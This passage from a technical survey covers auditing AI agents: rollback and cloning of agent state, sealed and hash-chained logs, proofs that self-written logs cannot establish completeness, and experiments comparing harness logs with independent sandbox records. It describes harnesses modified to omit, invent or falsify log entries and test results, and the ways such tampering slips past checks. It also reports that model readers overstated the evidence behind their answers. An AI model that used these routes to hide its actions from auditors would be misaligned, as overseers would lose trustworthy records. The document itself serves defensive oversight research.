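The standard defense is a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains how Intel SGX programs use one. Each time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and puts the new value inside the encrypted copy. Suppose the harness saves once a minute, so the 10:20 copy contains 20 and the 10:44 copy contains 44. If the host then supplies the 10:20 copy, the harness compares 20 with the counter's current value of 44 and refuses to continue.

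Such a counter is hard to find. *CVM-Store* (2026) notes that protected virtual machines have none and must rely on an outside party to keep one. Contacting that party after every change would be slow, so its design groups changes into periods called epochs and confirms each epoch as a whole. The host can still return the machine to the last confirmed epoch. In the stricter mode, the machine waits for confirmation before making further changes, and a crash loses at most one epoch. The faster mode can lose two. With one-minute epochs, the loss would cover one or two invoices. To avoid paying those twice, the harness would have to record each payment order and wait for the record to be confirmed before sending the order.

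#### Two copies at once

A counter doesn't prevent someone from starting two copies of the harness from the same, latest state. The counter value matches in both copies, both pass attestation, and both begin paying invoices. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) calls this cloning, and it creates a fork, in which one history continues in two different ways. The paper concludes that applications with monotonic counters can remain open to cloning, and that a complete defense requires a trusted third party, either a single service or a group of machines. That party could, for example, let only one copy at a time claim a given state.

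Version checks have a similar weakness. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) presents Keyfort, a system for small devices whose trusted monitor stores the latest version number of each protected program. This prevents an old and a new version from running together, but not two copies of the same version, so Keyfort needs a separate mechanism to prevent cloning.

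Operators can create clones without any attack. E2B, a service that provides isolated cloud environments for agents, can save an environment's files and memory and start several new environments from the same snapshot. This helps operators try different approaches to a task, but two copies of the invoice agent could then hold the same approval to pay supplier 118.

#### Moving to another machine

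Cloud providers sometimes move a running virtual machine to different hardware. A counter built into the old processor stays behind, so the new machine can't use it to check whether the state it received is the latest. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* describes a system called TALOS that moves the counter's value together with the program's state. If the new machine doesn't load the value correctly, the program stops. The bank should also ask for new platform evidence, because the earlier report was about the old processor.

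### Resumed agent sessions

Many harnesses can rewind an agent without restarting the machine, so the MITRE restart rule and a counter in the TEE may not apply. *Safe to Resume?* examines 12 such systems and finds large differences in what they restore. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the conversation and the progress of the task but not the files the agent has edited. The coding agent Cline lets a user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B restores files, memory and running programs but, like the others, cannot restore a bank balance.

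The paper proposes a requirement it calls execution continuity: the facts, decisions and effects that an agent carries across a restore must fit together in some valid history that had no restore. It identifies five ways to break this:

- The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state.
- The parts it contains come from different moments.
- The outside world has changed since the checkpoint.
- The model makes a different decision the second time.
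- Nobody recorded an effect that the agent had already caused.

The researchers tested five systems on 347 tasks each (1,735 runs) and found that such failures were common and could occur without anyone corrupting a checkpoint. Which failures occurred depended on what each system's checkpoints covered.

Like a monotonic counter, the defenses keep the important fact where a restore can't change it. *ACRFence* tested this with single-use approvals. A service that checked only an approval's signature accepted it again after a rewind in both trials, but one that kept its own list of used approvals refused it. *Always-On Agents* states a more general rule, that no rollback may give the agent more authority than it had before.

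*ACRFence* also proposes a recorder that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log by meaning, because the restored agent may not repeat its request exactly. If the agent is repeating a payment, it gets the recorded answer and no new payment is made. If the recipient has changed, the recorder blocks the request until someone explicitly marks the run as a new branch. The researchers haven't implemented this design, and the second model could make mistakes or be deceived.

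The log should therefore be stored outside anything a checkpoint restores, and the harness should log every restore. If the company rewinds its agent from entry 45 to the state after entry 30, the next entry should be number 46 and should record the rewind. Restoring the log along with the agent would delete entries 31 to 45 and leave a shorter but still valid chain.

### Receipts for recoveries

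When an operator restores a system after a crash, it usually records the recovery, if at all, in a private log that it can edit. *Continuity Receipts* (Nikolaichuk, 2026) proposes registering each recovery in a transparency log instead. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF in August, not a standard. It covers anything with state worth recovering, such as a database or a trained model, and would also suit an agent's saved state.

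Suppose the invoice agent's machine fails at 10:45 and the company restores the agent elsewhere at 10:50. The company, or whoever authorised the recovery, signs a statement with these contents:

- a stable name for the agent, which stays the same across recoveries
- a hash of the encrypted copy it used, and a hash of the state that came out
- the measurement of the new machine, and the attestation result behind it
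- how the verifier established that the attestation was fresh, or an admission that it didn't
- whether the recovery succeeded, partly succeeded or failed
- a hash of the statement about the previous recovery

The transparency log adds the statement and returns a signed receipt. Nikolaichuk recommends getting the receipt before anyone uses the recovered system, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to get rid of the record. The stable name lets an auditor find every registered recovery of the agent, and the link to the previous statement lets the auditor compare the company's account with the log's order. If the company omits an intervening recovery, checking software must report the gap, not repair it. The log should also include failed attempts, because a history of only successes could hide several near losses.

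A receipt proves only that a particular party registered a particular statement at a particular place in the log, not that the recovery happened, that the restored state matched the original, or that the attestation succeeded. The draft therefore forbids checking software from returning a simple yes or no. The software must separate what the company asserted, what the software verified itself, and what it could not check.

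The idea is still far from practical use. Nikolaichuk reports a prototype with no users, and no program yet implements the format. The prototype restored a language model byte for byte between data centers in Ohio and Ireland. But it doesn't verify attestation reports, and none of the 26 attestation files collected in testing contained a nonce from a verifier, so an attacker could have replayed them.

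### Tying the log to the runtime

Nothing yet links the company's sealed log to its runtime reports, so a culprit could pair a log from a doctored harness with passing reports from an approved one. To prevent this, the harness can create its sealing key inside the TEE at the start of each session and put a hash of the public key in the attestation report. The MITRE publisher already does this for its own signatures. A signature on a log entry then shows that the entry came from the session that the report describes, provided nobody has extracted the key.

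Each entry also needs a place in the sequence of runtime reports. The harness can add two values to the hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || i || s || c || mᵢ)

Here, s identifies the session and c is the number of the latest runtime report. The harness signs each hᵢ with the session's private key.

If report 37 passes and report 38 fails, the auditor knows the trouble began between them. Entry 38, written just before report 38, contains c = 37, so it falls in that interval even though the latest report at the time had passed. An auditor should accept an entry only if the reports before and after it both pass. If the reports are based only on samples, a brief change between two passes could still have affected the entry, so the cumulative record matters here too.

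This arrangement would also have made the deletion at 11:30 much harder to hide. If the TEE destroys the private key when the run ends at 11:00, the administrator can no longer remove entry 38 and re-sign the other entries. The administrator can still cut off the end of the log without detection unless an outside party holds the final hash. The key must also stay out of saved checkpoints, because restoring one would bring the key back. A full memory snapshot would give the same key to two copies of the harness.

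After a legitimate restart, the new session has a new key and a new identifier. Its first entry should include the old session's last hash, so an auditor can follow the run from one session to the next. If two copies continue from that hash, their identifiers will differ, and anyone who has both logs can see the fork.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists binding log entries to an attested environment as an open gap. It predicts that the engineering will be difficult because language models need a lot of memory, produce variable outputs and send them piece by piece. The invoice company could avoid much of that difficulty by protecting only its harness and calling a model over the internet. The signature on entry 38 would then cover the harness's record of the reply, but not the machine that produced the reply.

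## Can a log pass every check and still be incomplete?

Yes, a log can pass every check even if the harness never recorded one of the agent's actions. Suppose the invoice agent orders an extra payment at 10:50 and the harness writes no entry for it. Nothing has been removed from the log, so its sixty entries still have valid signatures and correct links, and its last hash matches the copy held by the outside party.

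*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposed a standard log format for agents. Under the March version, a checker tests the hash chain, any signatures and the order of the timestamps. The invoice log would pass all of these checks even with the payment missing.

Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves, under stated assumptions, that no seal on an organisation's own log can establish that all of its agent's actions followed a policy.

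### A claim that records can settle

In Zhao's example, a firm whose agent summarises and emails documents states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't test this yet, because the statement doesn't specify what counts as approval or which period it covers. Zhao requires four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

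The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The auditor will use the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

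There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one of these emails broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records establish that they cover every one of these emails and that each complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

### Two histories with the same log

The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes and signs its own log. This party may leave out an action but never records one that didn't happen. The proof also assumes that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge their records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

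Now compare two possible histories of the same month:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | A and B, both with grants | A and B with grants, C without one |
| Entries in the agent's log | A and B | A and B |
| Signatures, hash chain and outside anchor | All verify | All verify |
| Mail gateway's log | A and B | A, B and C |
| Did every email comply? | Yes | No |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same thing in both histories, so any rule must return the same verdict for both. Because "supported" would be wrong in History 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in History 1, a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

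The same argument applies to any log in which every entry complies. The agent could always have sent one more email that broke the policy, and its team could have left that email out of the log. The team's own records can therefore never support a claim that all the agent's actions complied. Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't change this, because they cover only the entries in the log, and those entries are the same whether or not an email was left out.

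Shaw (2026) reports in *No Decision Without a Record* that the latest revision of Sharif's draft adds signed statements of completeness. If the audited party signs the statement, it could sign the same one in both histories. The statement might still be useful if another source later reveals the omission, because the party could not claim that it never promised a complete log.

The gateway's log distinguishes the histories because email C appears in only one version of it. The auditor can conclude "supported" only with a record that would have changed if the agent had sent one more email that broke the policy.

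### Refuting the claim is easier than supporting it

A single email can refute the claim for the whole month. On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation that a user gave in the chat window, but no reference to a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. In every history consistent with these records, the email went out without a grant, so the verdict would be "contradicted" even if the firm had lost every other record for March.

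This works only because the server's log is complete. For another email, the agent's log again lists no grant, but the firm lost that hour of the server's log when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so that email is undecidable. Zhao treats the lost log as a record-keeping failure that should be reported separately.

For one email, the server recorded a person's approval of the recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered a matching email at 10:02:15. These records show that this email complied. To show that every email in March complied, the auditor would have to find the same match for each one. The auditor would also have to establish that no email could have left without passing through the gateway, because matching the recorded emails does not rule out an unrecorded one.

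### The fourth email

Suppose the agent's log contains three external emails with attachments, and the log's signatures and hash chain verify. The gateway's log has four such emails from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, so it may look like a second violation.

But the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and people can use the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness doesn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry, and in either case the email broke the policy. A person may also have sent it, in which case P-7's rule for the agent didn't apply. All of these histories fit the records, so whether the email broke the policy is undecidable.

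Without an outside anchor, somebody could also have deleted the entry and rebuilt the chain. An anchor made before the deletion would expose that, but it couldn't help the auditor choose between the other explanations. For that, the auditor would need to know which program sent the email, and Zhao recommends that the gateway record this.

The comparison is still useful because the auditor now knows which email to investigate. Without the comparison, the auditor would have had no reason to look for that email in the agent's log.

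### If the audited party can also invent entries

In this model, every entry describes something that happened. If the audited party can also invent entries, more histories fit the same records. A sound rule has to be right in all of them, so no claim becomes easier to support or refute.

Some refutations no longer work if entries in the agent's log could be false. The gateway shows that the email to the press address left from the agent's account, but only the agent's log identifies the agent as the sender. If that entry could be false, a person might have sent the email, and the verdict returns to "undecidable". The firm has little reason to invent a violation of its own policy, but an intruder might invent one to blame the agent, and a faulty harness could record one by accident. If the gateway recorded which program sent the email, the refutation would no longer depend on the agent's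 log.

Invented entries also make comparing totals unreliable. A harness could omit the email to the press address and invent a harmless one to a client, leaving four emails in each log. The auditor therefore has to match recipients and attachments in both directions, as Dai and colleagues do. An email found only in the gateway's log is a possible omission, and one found only in the agent's log is a possible invention.

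### If the independent record is wrong

An error in an independent record can lead the auditor to a wrong verdict. The auditor may accuse an agent that complied if the authorization server failed to record a grant, or clear an agent that broke the rules if the gateway missed an email.

Even a small clock error can lead to a false accusation. In *Disclosure Evidence*, another individual IETF draft, Dogru (2026) compares a database's own activity counters with the receipts that a gateway writes when an agent reads data through it. Suppose the comparison period starts at 10:00:00 and the agent reads a table one second later. If the gateway's clock is three seconds slow, it stamps the receipt 09:59:58, before the period began. The database then counts a read that has no matching receipt, just as it would if the agent had bypassed the gateway. Dogru reports a three-second difference in the real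 case that revealed the problem.

The draft calls such a result "indeterminate" unless the operator has declared a maximum clock difference and the receipt falls outside the period by more than that. It also doesn't assume either account is complete. If the database's counters go down during the period, the whole comparison fails, so an attacker who resets them gets an error instead of a clean report.

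Whether a log source counts as independent also depends on who is checking. Zhao treats the mail gateway and authorization server as independent because other teams in the firm run them. That may satisfy the firm's internal auditors. But a customer who suspects the whole firm would count those teams as part of the audited party, so the proof would apply to their logs too.

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) instead have outside services record the agent's requests as they arrive. In the invoice run, the bank's record would include the extra payment at 10:50. They acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the parts collude.

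### If an attested harness logs every call

The proof works only if an action can go unlogged. Suppose attestation establishes that the approved harness is running. Suppose also that this harness logs every email before sending it and that no email can leave any other way. History 2 is then impossible, because email C would have an entry. The harness's log can therefore serve as the independent record, even though the harness runs on the firm's machine.

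Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a version of this as future work, which would attest the gateway that runs the agent's tools. An outsider could then check that the running code matches a published version, instead of trusting the operator to leave the recorder on. They don't expect this to guarantee a complete log, because an attacker might steal the attestation key or act outside the attested code.

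Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it logs every call, and the released version of SWE-agent doesn't log every call. If the agent can run shell commands, it might write a script that sends twenty emails. The harness would log the command that started the script, but not necessarily the emails.

A correct harness can still lose entries in a crash. Shaw studied this with Oathpost, a program that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. Oathpost saves each decision in a hash chain before sending it to the client, and doesn't send the decision if it can't save it. Shaw made Oathpost and the services it depends on fail in 13 ways, including crashes, network cuts and full storage. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the chain.

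For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm a decision as saved before the data was on disk. In five runs, database crashes erased seven decisions that Oathpost had already sent to clients, with at least one lost in each run. Every chain still verified because the crashes had removed only the newest entries.

Saving first limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions a second before delays grew, far more than the invoice agent needs. Saving first also leaves records of actions that may not have happened. In the main test, 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit at which Oathpost's client gives up, and 287 other requests got no answer although the chain contained a decision. If the client refuses calls when it gets no answer in time, the chain will contain an approval for a call that never ran. So if an auditor reads approvals as actions,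 an honest harness can also break Zhao's assumption that every entry describes a real action.

The result also depends on configuration and coverage. By default, Oathpost's client lets a call run when it gets no answer, and writes a marker to record this. Shaw also assumes that the operator is honest and that every call goes through Oathpost.

Sardianos and colleagues try to expose omissions by placing recorders outside the agents' control at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers the events it sees, so a missing entry leaves a gap. This works only if the recorder assigns the number before anyone can drop the event, and it doesn't cover channels without a recorder. The operator therefore seals a list of the recorded channels and the known unrecorded ones before the system starts work. An investigator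 can later use the list to tell whether evidence has disappeared or the operator never planned to collect it.

### What a sealed log is still good for

Designers of sealed logs often acknowledge this limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal. Their recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives every event. This is a reasonable division of work, since a recorder can't control actions that bypass it.

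Integrity alone also makes concealment harder. Without a seal, the firm can wait for a complaint and then delete any embarrassing entries. With a sealed and anchored log, it has to omit the email when it is sent, before it knows which emails anyone will ask about. Brömme warns that a compromised system could do this by suppressing the real message and anchoring a harmless substitute. But if the harness accurately records the email to the press address and an outside party holds the anchor, the firm can't remove the entry in April without detection. That entry identifies the agent as the sender, so the log helps refute the firm's claim.

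*Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao's work extends, calls integrity foundational because without it someone could have altered any of the other evidence. It grades protection from 0, for records that anyone can change unnoticed, to 3, for signed records. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Many agent logs therefore lack even the protection of a seal, although a log with the top grade could still omit the fourth email.

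Zhao's standard of proof is also stricter than the one auditors normally use. A sound rule must never be wrong, whereas financial auditors test samples and disregard errors too small to matter. Zhao's model includes neither practice. An auditor could reasonably treat a sealed log from a well-run firm as some evidence that its agent complied, even though the log can't settle whether it did. Zhao hasn't tested how well the method works in practice, and the email case is a constructed example. The proposed test would involve planting known violations, deleting selected records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

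## How much does a second, independent record reveal?

When the invoice harness leaves the 10:50 payment out of its log, an auditor can find the gap only with a record that the harness didn't write. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues measured how much such a record reveals. They ran coding agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment that kept its own record of each run, and compared that record with the harness's log.

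The study used five harnesses. Aider, cline and opencode are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent come from research. All five worked on the same fourteen programming tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreate failures from real software incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs in open-source projects. Each harness tried each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. The study repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 for another 84.

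The team registered its procedures and predictions in dated entries before each experiment. This safeguard is useful because people who write checking rules after reading the logs can adjust the rules until they fit. Of the 59 predictions registered for the later experiments, 45 held, and the paper lists the ones that failed.

### Sixteen frameworks and one dishonest harness

Before running anything, the team audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Only three kept a log that adds new entries without changing old ones. The runtime wrote each of these logs, and only one had a checksum, which the runtime also computed.

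A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the other, aider. People who rechecked aider without seeing either model's verdict reached the same verdict as the first model. Two people rechecked 33 of the first model's verdicts about other properties and agreed with 26, one fewer than the team's minimum, so the team dropped its claims about those properties. The audit also leaves out Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

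Any of these frameworks could easily add a hash chain. To test whether this would help, the team added one to aider's log and then modified aider to write false logs. In 14 runs, the modified aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence stating that the agent had rerun every test and all had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

With GPT-5.5 as the model, the logs saved by unmodified SWE-agent lacked tool calls on 19 of 28 runs, and 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%) were missing altogether. The model had sent 21 of these alongside other calls, which SWE-agent rejects. Another 14 contained a setting called "timeout", which GPT-5.5 tends to add and SWE-agent doesn't accept. The team couldn't explain the remaining two. SWE-agent notified the model of both kinds of rejection, so the model received information about the run that the saved log lacked.

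Such gaps were uncommon in the other harnesses. The team's checks found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs were misleading, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. The number also depended on the model. In 28 runs with each model, SWE-agent produced 4 misleading logs with Claude, 12 with DeepSeek and 15 with GPT-5.5. An operator who changes only the model could therefore end up with less complete logs.

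### What careful readers notice

The team used three language models and a panel of volunteers to test whether an expert who reads a log closely could tell that something is wrong with it. Each reader received a log written by the harness and two items the harness did not write: the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code.

The readers had to name the fault the agent had worked on and judge whether anyone had altered the log. For the second task, the team copied 115 logs from the Claude runs and made one change to each copy by removing an entry, rewriting an entry, or adding an invented one. No reader saw the two versions side by side.

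| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered log altered | Called a clean log altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The logs were useful for understanding a run. From the final code alone, no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs. But none of the readers could reliably detect tampering. Gemini found most of the altered logs only because it flagged so many logs overall. At these rates, if an auditor had 1,000 logs and ten were altered, Claude would flag about five of the ten along with 50 clean logs, and Gemini would flag eight or nine along with more than 400 clean logs.

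These figures apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would be easier to catch. The team kept improving its editing script until Claude, shown both versions together, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time, down from 83.7% at the start. The fault-naming rates may be somewhat too high, since three people who regraded a sample of the answers were stricter than the models that had graded them.

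The reader models also overstated the independent support for their answers. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and state whether something other than the agent's own words supported it. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek reported such support for 87%, 96% and 94% of their answers. A mechanical rule that traced each quotation to its writer found it for only 69%, 41% and 48%, even though the rule counted tool output that the harness itself had filed. Some of the quoted passages weren't in the material at all. Auditors should therefore be wary when a model reports that the evidence supports its summary of a log.

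Claude's assessment of the logs from the dishonest aider depended on what it was asked. When the team asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the invented sentence about passing tests as the agent's own report in all 14 runs. When the team asked outright whether the log was faithful, Claude flagged all 14, probably because the log contained no output from the supposed test run. But asking outright didn't help detect omissions. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, while DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 honest ones.

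### Comparing two records in both directions

A harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so the sandbox recorded each run at those two points. A proxy program passed messages between the harness and the model and kept a copy of each. To capture the harness's actions, the sandbox recorded every process that started and every file that changed. It later also recorded each process's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. All of this went into a hash-chained record outside the harness's control, and a public timestamp service stamped the record's latest hash. Another program copied the harness's log as it grew, which exposes any edit made to the file afterward.

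The comparison then works like this:

1. A rule for each log format splits the log into items. An item is one piece of the model's text, the contents of one tool call, or one tool output.
2. The omission check takes each item in the independent record and looks for it in the log. If it isn't there, the harness left it out or somebody removed it.
3. The reverse check takes each item in the log and looks for it in the independent record. If it isn't there, somebody invented or rewrote it.
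4. A short list of exemptions covers text that a harness has good reason to write itself, such as a note that the run has ended.

No reader has to judge whether an entry seems plausible. The rule for each format takes 15 to 26 lines of code, and the rest of the system takes about 230.

In the invoice run, the proxy's copy would include the model's request for the extra payment at 10:50, so the omission check would report it missing from the log. The same check would report the deletion of entry 38. If the harness had changed 7,200 euros to 1,200 in an entry, the reverse check would find no message with the lower amount. The record of file changes would show the replaced configuration file if the recorder watched that folder and not just the harness's own processes.

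Zhao proves that no one can tell from a self-written log alone whether it is complete. To check the claim that an agent's log contains all its external actions, Zhao recommends the same two-way comparison, using an independent record that every such action must reach.

Giving a reader the independent record isn't enough. When the team added it to the models' material for the Claude runs, the models' success at naming the fault changed by at most two points. The team didn't ask the models to look for alterations using both records, so the study doesn't show whether a model could compare the records as well as the rules did.

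### How many alterations the comparison found

The team tried the comparison on progressively more realistic cases.

| Logs | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest aider | 28 of 28 | None of 28 ordinary aider logs |
| Claude runs, with the original available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 after more exemptions |
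| GPT-5.5 runs, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | None of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs with cline and opencode, added later | 52 of 56 | None of 56 |

In the Claude runs, the checks could compare an altered log with the original, which a real auditor doesn't have. Most of the misses were SWE-agent logs, on which the team had run only the omission check. The DeepSeek runs were a fairer test because the checks worked from one log at a time. They found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewritten entries and 38 of 43 inventions.

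The weakness of the DeepSeek test is its false alarms. With only the exemptions that the team had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, nearly a third. Most of these alarms occurred because a harness often logs a run's last tool output but never sends it to the model, so the proxy has no copy. The team had exempted this case in advance for one log format and, after reading the logs, extended the exemption to two others. With every exemption in place, the check still flagged one clean log. But the team had partly fitted the exemptions to these same logs, so this result is too favourable to count as a test.

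The GPT-5.5 runs removed that doubt. The team fixed every rule and exemption before the first run, and the reverse check then flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The omission check reported missing items in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, and those items were in fact missing. SWE-agent had lost calls on 19 runs, so the check failed to flag four incomplete logs. When the team compared each of 199 clean logs with the independent record of a different run, the reverse check flagged all of them, so the rules weren't so loose that they would accept anything.

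The checks raised no false alarms in 84 logs, but that is a small sample. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. A company with 1,000 runs a day could then get 35 false alarms a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one. The exemptions can also let tampering go undetected. One of the two alterations that the checks missed had changed a failed test to a passed one in the final tool output, which is exempt from the reverse check.

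The later runs with cline and opencode extended the test to all five log formats under the same rules. Their total of 52 depends partly on a correction made afterward. The team's registered scoring script couldn't read opencode's exported database properly and found only three of its eight omissions. Once the team decoded the export, the same check found all eight.

To test the rules against an attacker who knew them, the team gave them to a language model and asked it to add invented entries that would escape detection. The original reverse check caught 65 of 100 attempts, made in two rounds of 50. A version with a one-line repair, which the team finalized before the second round, caught all 50 attempts in that round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs that the original had passed.

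### A harness that also lies to the model

A harness can defeat a comparison of messages by sending the model the same false information that it writes in the log. The proxy then records that information as a genuine message, and the two records match.

The team built this case with mini-swe-agent. A small added program waited for the task's test to fail, then replaced the output with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. It did this on 11 of 14 runs; the other three had no failure to hide. The proxy's copy contained the false result each time. But a test program returns a different exit code when a test fails, and the sandbox had recorded that code as the process ended. Comparing exit codes revealed the false result on all 11 runs and raised no alarm on 14 ordinary ones.

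Twelve of the 14 agents fixed the bug. The team had predicted that at least half would leave it in place, because the agents saw only passing test results. For the other two runs, Claude correctly judged from the log alone that the bug remained. When it was also given the independent record, it changed its answer and judged the bug fixed in both runs. The same false result now appeared in two places, which made it look better supported.

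Exit codes can reveal only some kinds of tampering. The sandbox recorded that a process had failed, but not what it had printed. If the invoice harness changed a supplier's account number before showing it to the model, the lookup tool would still return its usual exit code. To detect the change, the company would have to record the tool's output before the harness received it.

### Can the harness or the operator get around the record?

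The comparison is only useful if the harness can't write to the independent record or act without being recorded. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team gave the harness its own database account, which couldn't add entries to the sandbox's part of the record, and blocked its network access except through the proxy. No outside connection that bypassed the proxy succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

An invoice agent is harder to confine this way. Besides the model, it has to reach a supplier database and a bank, and each of those connections needs its own recorder. Otherwise the harness could send the bank a payment order that did not come from the model, and the proxy would have no record of it.

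Tampering by the operator is harder to detect than tampering by the harness, because the operator controls the sandbox. The study assumed an honest operator. A dishonest one could remove the database's protections and rewrite the independent record to match a false log. The timestamped hashes might expose this, but only if an outsider had kept the original hashes.

The model's provider may keep its own copies of the messages, which can be used to check the operator. For the three harnesses in the main GPT-5.5 test, the team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the proxy's copy byte for byte. An auditor who distrusted the operator could therefore have compared the log with the provider's copies and reached the same findings.

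This worked less well for cline and opencode, which receive the model's replies piece by piece. The provider returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. All the returned copies matched, but more than a quarter of the calls had no outside copy to compare. The provider also has no information about processes and files, so it can't confirm the exit codes that exposed the harness's false reports. The team tested only one provider.

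Running a second recorder takes few resources. The independent record needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. The team's version held 2.78 times as much, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a company from doing this, but the study's short runs provide little evidence about an agent that works for days. A longer run has more items to compare, so a check has more chances to raise a false alarm. It may also include restarts, saved checkpoints and software updates, none of which were tested in the fourteen tasks. All the tasks were programming problems in a sandbox that one research team operated. A company that wants to use the method on a customer-service agent would first have to write rules for its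 log format and then measure the false alarms itself.

### Earlier ways to hold two accounts of one event

The idea of checking one party's record against another's is much older than AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applied it to networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps its own hash-chained log, and the computers exchange signed hashes whenever they exchange messages.

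Suppose the invoice harness and the bank both used PeerReview. A payment order would go through these steps:

1. The harness writes the order in its log, signs the latest hash, and sends the order to the bank with the signed hash.
2. The bank checks the signature, writes the order in its own log, and returns a signed hash as an acknowledgment.
3. Each side forwards the other's signed hashes to witnesses, which are other computers assigned to watch that side.
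4. The witnesses ask for the full log and check that it fits every hash they have received.

If the company later produced a log without the 10:50 payment, its hashes would not match the hash it had signed for the bank. The bank couldn't invent an order either, because its log entry has to contain the harness's signature. If the company kept one log for the bank and another for its suppliers, the witnesses would detect this once they had hashes from both, because no single chain could contain all of those hashes.

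The witnesses then go further than the *Hearsay* comparison by running a trusted copy of the software on the logged inputs and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. This requires deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. As Otsuka and colleagues pointed out, a language model may not be deterministic. A witness could still replay the harness by treating the model's recorded replies as inputs, but would have to accept those replies without checking them.

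PeerReview also can't check whether an outside input is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Catching that would take another weather station or a satellite image. If a computer doesn't answer, the others can only suspect it, because its messages may be late. If two dishonest computers exchange a message and both hide it, no other computer can detect it unless it affects what those two do later. With full detection, the number of extra messages rises with the square of the number of computers. In the original tests, this limited the system to hundreds of computers, though accepting a small chance of missing a fault lets it grow much larger.

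PeerReview's other drawback is that programmers have to build it into each application. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, avoided this by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine. The layer below the virtual machine logs every network message and any event that could make a second run go differently, such as the exact moment when a hardware signal arrived. An auditor can replay the whole machine from a trusted copy and look for the first point where the two runs differ.

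The auditor doesn't need to trust the recording layer, because changes by the layer's owner can be detected. If the owner changes the log, it no longer matches the signed hashes that other parties hold, and changing the software makes the replay give different results.

As a test case, the team examined 26 downloadable cheats for the online shooting game Counterstrike. It found that all of them had to be installed inside the virtual machine, so a replay would expose every one. Detecting 22 of them depended on how they were built, and a skilled player might rebuild those to work from outside the virtual machine. The other four, such as unlimited ammunition, would be detectable in any form because no unmodified copy of the game could produce the same messages. The recording lowered the game's frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 megabytes of log per hour.

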